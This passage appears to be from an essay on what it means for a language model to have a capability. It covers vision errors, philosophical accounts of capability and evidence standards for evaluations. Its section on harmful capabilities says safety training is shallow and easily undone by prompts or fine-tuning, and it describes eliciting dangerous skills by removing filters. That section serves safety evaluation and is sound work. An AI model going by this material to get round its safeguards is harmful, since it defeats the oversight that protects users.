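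An evaluator could ask the question about the mugs without the picture. If the model often says 4, then an occasional 4 with the picture is only weak evidence that it used the picture. If it usually says something else, the right answer probably came from the picture.

Giving an agent more attempts can be informative when it is unlikely to succeed by guessing. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) compared an agent before and after further training. The trained version did significantly better on single attempts, but with five attempts per task the difference was no longer significant, and with 20 it had almost disappeared. The training seems mainly to have made the agent more dependable on tasks it could already solve. Comparing results over repeated attempts is another way to investigate whether training taught a skill or brought out one the agent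 already had, although solving a task once in 20 attempts is a generous standard for having the skill.

### Errors in reading pictures

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Faisal reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%.

How much worse the models are at vision depends on how many of the prompts test it. The error rate on vision prompts would be about 1.8 times the rate on the others if 60% of the prompts tested vision, and about four times that rate if 40% did.

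Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Extra reasoning is a restoring intervention that gives the model no new information about the question, so when it corrects an answer to a text question, the model probably had the necessary skill and had made a careless mistake or followed a habit. Habit is a plausible cause in this exam because 13 of the families contain instructions that require a model to suppress its natural output.

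When a model reasons about a picture, it can only use what it has already perceived in the image. If it has misread a blue letter as green, it can think for longer and still answer green. The smaller benefit therefore suggests a capability deficit in perception. Hu and colleagues' results for image and video tasks fit this explanation, since most errors on spatial and temporal tasks remained even when the models had the right answers to the earlier steps.

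A model that reads a sign correctly on some attempts has some ability to read it, so the deficit may be only partial. More reasoning may also not address the problem. A person who can't make out a small letter looks more closely instead of thinking harder, but the models in this test couldn't use code to crop or enlarge the picture.

An evaluator could split the neon sign task into two simpler tests. The first would give the model the words as typed text and ask for the third letter of each. The second would show each of those letters enlarged and ask for its colour. A model that failed the second test would have trouble with colour even when the letters are enlarged. If it passed both tests every time but kept failing on the whole sign, it would more likely be struggling to find the right letters in the picture or to keep five results in order.

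## What it takes for a model to have a capability

Suppose a language model answers 89 when asked for 27 + 62 in base 9. When an evaluator adds the sentence "This sum is not in base 10", the model gives the right answer, 100. Over several hundred new sums, it scores 5% without the reminder and 95% with it, although the reminder adds no information to the question. Whether this hypothetical model can add in base 9 depends on what it means to have a capability, and there are at least four accounts of that.

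### Reliable success if the model tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed whenever it tried. They adapt the idea from a long debate about human abilities. A model counts as trying to add, whether or not it wants anything, if addition explains its output better than alternatives such as guessing or copying a number from the prompt.

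They test for a capability by changing the question. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay at 57 when "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model would also output 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't adding.

An evaluator who follows this approach discards every output that wasn't an attempt at the task. The model has the capability if its remaining outputs are reliably correct under some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt. Without the reminder, the invented model would probably still answer 89 if the question said base 8, where the correct answer is 111. Those answers would ignore the base, so they wouldn't be attempts at base-9 addition and wouldn't count against the model. If its answers change with the base when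 it gets the reminder, the 95% score shows that it has the capability.

The hardest case for this account is a model that never tries. If training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to produce hate speech, we would want to say that the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin concede this problem, which philosophers had already raised about people, and suggest also requiring that the model have an available action that would lead to success. An action is available only to the extent that the model is likely to produce it. This seems to handle the extreme case, but it makes having an ability a matter of degree.

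Discarding outputs is also risky. A model that attempts only 5 sums out of 100 and gets all 5 right has a perfect record based on very little evidence. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about claims based on such a narrow range.

### Competence that conditions can hide

Psychologists usually describe competence as knowledge. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone defines it as the internal rules and states that explain what a system can do, and points out that other limits may stop the system from showing it. For example, babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats than at an object resting on a surface. They evidently expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

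*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tests the linguistic knowledge of six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. As Hu and Frank later did, Hu and Levy compared each model's answers to questions about language with the probabilities it assigned directly, such as those of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The two methods would give the same result for a model that could report its own predictions perfectly, but for these models the results differed. Reading the probabilities directly generally gave scores similar to or better than those from prompting. Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a prompted question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

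By Firestone's definition, the base-9 model has the competence, because a reminder with no new information can't have taught it to carry at nine. Hu and Levy's method might not reveal that competence. A model that answers 89 has usually assigned 89 a higher probability than the correct answer, so reading the probabilities after the same question would show the same error.

On this account, it is hard to decide which limits are superficial. Firestone counts a short working memory as a limit on performance when someone loses track of a long sentence, but for a person doing long multiplication in their head, memory seems to be part of the skill. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a failure is superficial if its cause lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. By this test, a calculator with a cracked screen can still multiply, but one with a fault in the circuit that carries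 digits can't. The test is sensible, but applying it to a language model requires knowing which parts of the model explain its successes.

### Success that survives a change

Many machine-learning researchers define a capability by what a model does across a range of conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if the model's score, averaged over many questions and ways of asking them, is well above a baseline and holds up under minor changes of meaning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. On this view, a model's failure to adapt to a changed task is itself a deficit in capability.

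The base-9 model doesn't meet a definition of capability based on robust success, because one redundant sentence changes its score by 90 points. But *The Master Key Hypothesis* also distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. By that distinction, the model's skill is latent. So even if we define capability as robust success, we need a term for a skill that a model has but doesn't normally show.

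One objection to this standard is that people would fail it too. In *Deflating Deflationism*, a paper about whether language models have minds, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) cite the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this mistake that they don't know the story. The researchers think models may fail altered riddles for a similar reason, by matching the question too quickly to an answer they have learned.

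Someone who defines capability by robust success can reply that a model may lapse occasionally and still have a high average. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* does not treat a single failed item as a diagnosis, since the failure may reflect ambiguous wording or a random slip. The comparison with people is also limited, because people in the Princeton study answered four-fifths of the altered riddles correctly and the models only half. The errors may have a similar cause in both, but the models made them more often.

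Whether a model counts as having a capability depends on how much variation it is required to handle. Grzankowski and colleagues call a related difficulty the specificity problem. The invented model can add in base 9 if that means only carrying at nine, but not if it includes noticing the base without a reminder. An evaluator can at least avoid confusion by stating the range of conditions along with the claim.

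### A mechanism inside the model

On the fourth account, a model has a capability if it contains a suitable mechanism. Millière and Rathkopf come close to this position. They define competence as the computational capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, and judge it by how general and flexible a system's computations are. By that standard, a general method for adding would make a model competent at addition even if no person adds that way, but a huge table of memorised sums would not.

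Researchers can investigate whether a model has a capability by altering part of its internal computation and observing the effect on its answers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) argues that such interventions, together with careful control of a model's training data, could help test hypotheses about linguistic competence.

A model can have a general method that its scores don't reveal, as in one of the addition experiments that Millière and Rathkopf cite. In that 2022 study, Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. (Finding the last digit of a base-9 sum is the same task with nine as the fixed number. Since 7 + 5 is twelve, the remainder is 3.) The model learned a general method, but memorised answers interfered with it until further training removed them. Before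 then, an evaluator looking only at scores would have concluded that the model could recall sums but not work them out.

A second study (Zhong et al., 2023) found that even a fully trained model of this kind can contain several methods at once. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a cruder method could interfere with a better one and lower the model's score.

These results show that a hidden method is possible, but they come from small models trained on one narrow task. They don't establish that GPT-4 had a working method for base 9 when Wu and colleagues tested it. Not everyone agrees that the experiments are about reasoning, either. Nwadike and colleagues use "reasoning" only for a search in which each step depends on the last and the model has to decide when to stop. They class a model's delayed discovery of a general rule as "comprehension", which they place between recall and reasoning.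 They also argue that a model can't carry out an open-ended search in a single pass through its network, so the working it writes out is better evidence about reasoning.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experiment that is closer to ordinary language. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat part of its internal computation before it produces a word. In one test sentence, someone put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars, and the model had to supply the word for what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. Its scores on reasoning benchmarks also rose with more repetitions.

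Millière and Rathkopf take this as a sign that the model already had the competence but lacked the computation to show it. The model may instead do the reasoning during the extra repetitions, in which case it had not yet done so when it favoured "jars". The single sentence also has only two plausible answers, so a switch from one to the other is weak evidence by itself.

A more basic objection to the mechanism account is that a mechanism might never affect what a model does. If a model had a method for adding in base 9 but always used base 10 out of habit, it would be odd to tell a user that the model can add in base 9. A defender can reply that discovering the method would still matter to a developer, who would need to weaken the habit rather than teach the method. That seems right, but the mechanism then helps explain the model's behaviour rather than being a capability anyone could rely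 on.

The four accounts give these verdicts on the invented model:

| Account | Can it add in base 9? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It would succeed if it tried | Yes | Even with the reminder, its answers don't change when the base does |
| It has a competence that conditions can hide | Yes | It fails on longer sums, which suggests that it had memorised the short ones |
| It succeeds under changed conditions | Not yet, though the skill is latent | It scores 95% without the reminder, however the question is worded |
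| It has a suitable mechanism | The scores can't settle it | Researchers find a part of the model that carries at nine, and disabling it ruins the answers |

The first three accounts differ less than the table suggests, because both scores are valid under all three. The accounts differ in which score the word "can" refers to.

### When a failure counts against a capability

Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by others. The tutor begins to suspect that the student has cheated or memorised reused questions. Critics of language models often reason the same way. They argue that a model with a capability would succeed on every kind of task for which that capability is enough, so if it fails on one kind, we should be less confident that it has the capability.

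This is an inference to the best explanation, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that it works only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the capability. Their example is that language models have had difficulty counting the r's in "strawberry". A model receives the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so its failure seems more like a problem with perceiving the letters than with counting them.

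When a failure has another possible explanation, it is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, but it can still be evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can count, and that a model that can't count would fail the strawberry question 95% of the time. If a model that can count would fail 40% of the time because it reads text in chunks, a failure lowers the chance that the model can count from 50% to about 30%. If it would also fail 95% of the time, a failure leaves the chance at 50%.

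### Excuses that can be tested

A sceptic can reply that defenders of a capability can always explain away a failure. If the model still fails when it receives the letters separately, they can say that perhaps the prompt was confusing, the model needed more time, or some other habit interfered. If they can keep adding reasons like these, no result could count against the claim that the model has the capability, and we couldn't use that claim to predict anything.

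The reply is fair against an excuse that someone invents after each failure, but it doesn't apply to an excuse that leads to a risky prediction. Firestone's second example is a chimpanzee named Nim. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised Nim with people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. If the vocal tract had been the obstacle, he should have done better with signs than he did, so the result strengthened the case for a missing capability.

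For the strawberry question, a testable excuse would meet these conditions:

- It names the obstacle before the test. Here it is that the model can't see individual letters.
- It predicts that removing the obstacle will help. The model should succeed when someone types the word as "s t r a w b e r r y".
- It predicts where else the model will fail. The model should also miscount letters in other long words, but not the apples in a written list of fruit.
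- The help doesn't do the task. A model that is known to count badly should still fail with the letters spaced out.

If the model also fails the spaced version, that is further evidence that it can't count. Suppose a model that can count would fail that version 10% of the time, and one that can't would fail it 95% of the time. If the two failures are otherwise unrelated, the chance that the model can count falls from 30% to about 4%.

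A model may fail a task because it got an earlier step wrong. To test this explanation, the evaluator can give the model the correct result of that step and, as a control, an incorrect one, as Hu and colleagues did on image tasks. If both help equally, the earlier step probably didn't cause the failure.

The proposed explanation for the base-9 model's low score is that it falls back on base 10. If so, most of its wrong answers should be correct base-10 sums, a reminder to use base 9 should be enough to restore its score, and the same reminder shouldn't help a model that has never learned to carry at nine. The invented scores fit the second prediction, and an evaluator could check the other two in an afternoon.

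### Claiming that a model cannot do something harmful

These distinctions matter most when someone has to decide whether to release a model or rely on it. Suppose a developer says that a model can't write working instructions for making a dangerous chemical, because it produced none in 100 requests. If it refused all 100, it never tried, in Harding and Sharadin's terms, and the developer has measured how often it refuses rather than whether it can write the instructions.

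They argue that the usual training to make models harmless mostly affects how often a model tries to do something harmful. This training changes the model relatively little, further training can easily undo it, and prompts designed to get around it often succeed. Similarly, even if a filter blocked every dangerous answer, the model behind it would still have the ability, and only the combined system would lack it.

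To claim that a model lacks a skill, an evaluator needs evidence that the deficit remains after serious attempts to bring the skill out. Those attempts would include removing filters, trying many prompts, allowing tools and long reasoning, and perhaps briefly training the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computation this training needs could measure how hard the skill is to bring out. The evaluator should also report refusals separately from genuine attempts that failed. Component tests could then show what the model can't do, for instance if it gets a necessary step wrong even when given the correct results of all earlier steps.

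The standard of reliability also has to be different for some harmful capabilities. Harding and Sharadin note that we may be concerned if there is any situation in which the model succeeds. One hundred genuine attempts with no success are compatible with a success rate of about 3%. At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A single success matters less if the person can't tell which answer is right.

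Testing can't prove that no better method of drawing out the skill exists, so evaluators can report only which methods they tried and that the model failed with them.

### Claiming that a model is fit for use

One success after hours of careful prompting is enough to refute the claim that a model can't do a task. Someone who wants to deploy the model needs evidence that it succeeds when a customer types a question once.

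*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recommends asking what exactly a developer claims, what the test measured, and whether the two match. It applies these questions to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. The guide concludes that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Such a score is not enough to show that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, and it gives little support to the claim that the model can reason generally.

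In their guide, Salaudeen and colleagues also propose that before a system is deployed in a critical area such as healthcare, its developer should state which claims the tests support and why. They focus mainly on developers who claim too much, but warn that poor tests could also make an unsafe system seem safe. Having to justify the claim in this way would reveal the mistake of the developer who took 100 refusals as proof of inability.

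A model can be fit for some uses without having a general capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who has memorised which of an auction house's vases are Ming and which are forgeries, and who does his job perfectly as long as he sees only those vases. A model that has memorised its test questions could be useful in the same limited way, but it would fail when the questions changed, and most users can't guarantee that their questions will stay the same. To claim that a model is fit for work in which the questions may change, a developer needs to show that it adapts to the changes it is likely to meet, without help that users won't give.

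For the base-9 model, the relevant score is 5% if users will type their own questions without a reminder. The developer could instead include the reminder in the instructions sent with every question and test that system. But "This sum is not in base 10" would be false for most sums, and the model might start getting ordinary addition wrong. It would be safer to tell the model to check which base each question uses, and the developer would have to test that instruction on sums in both bases.
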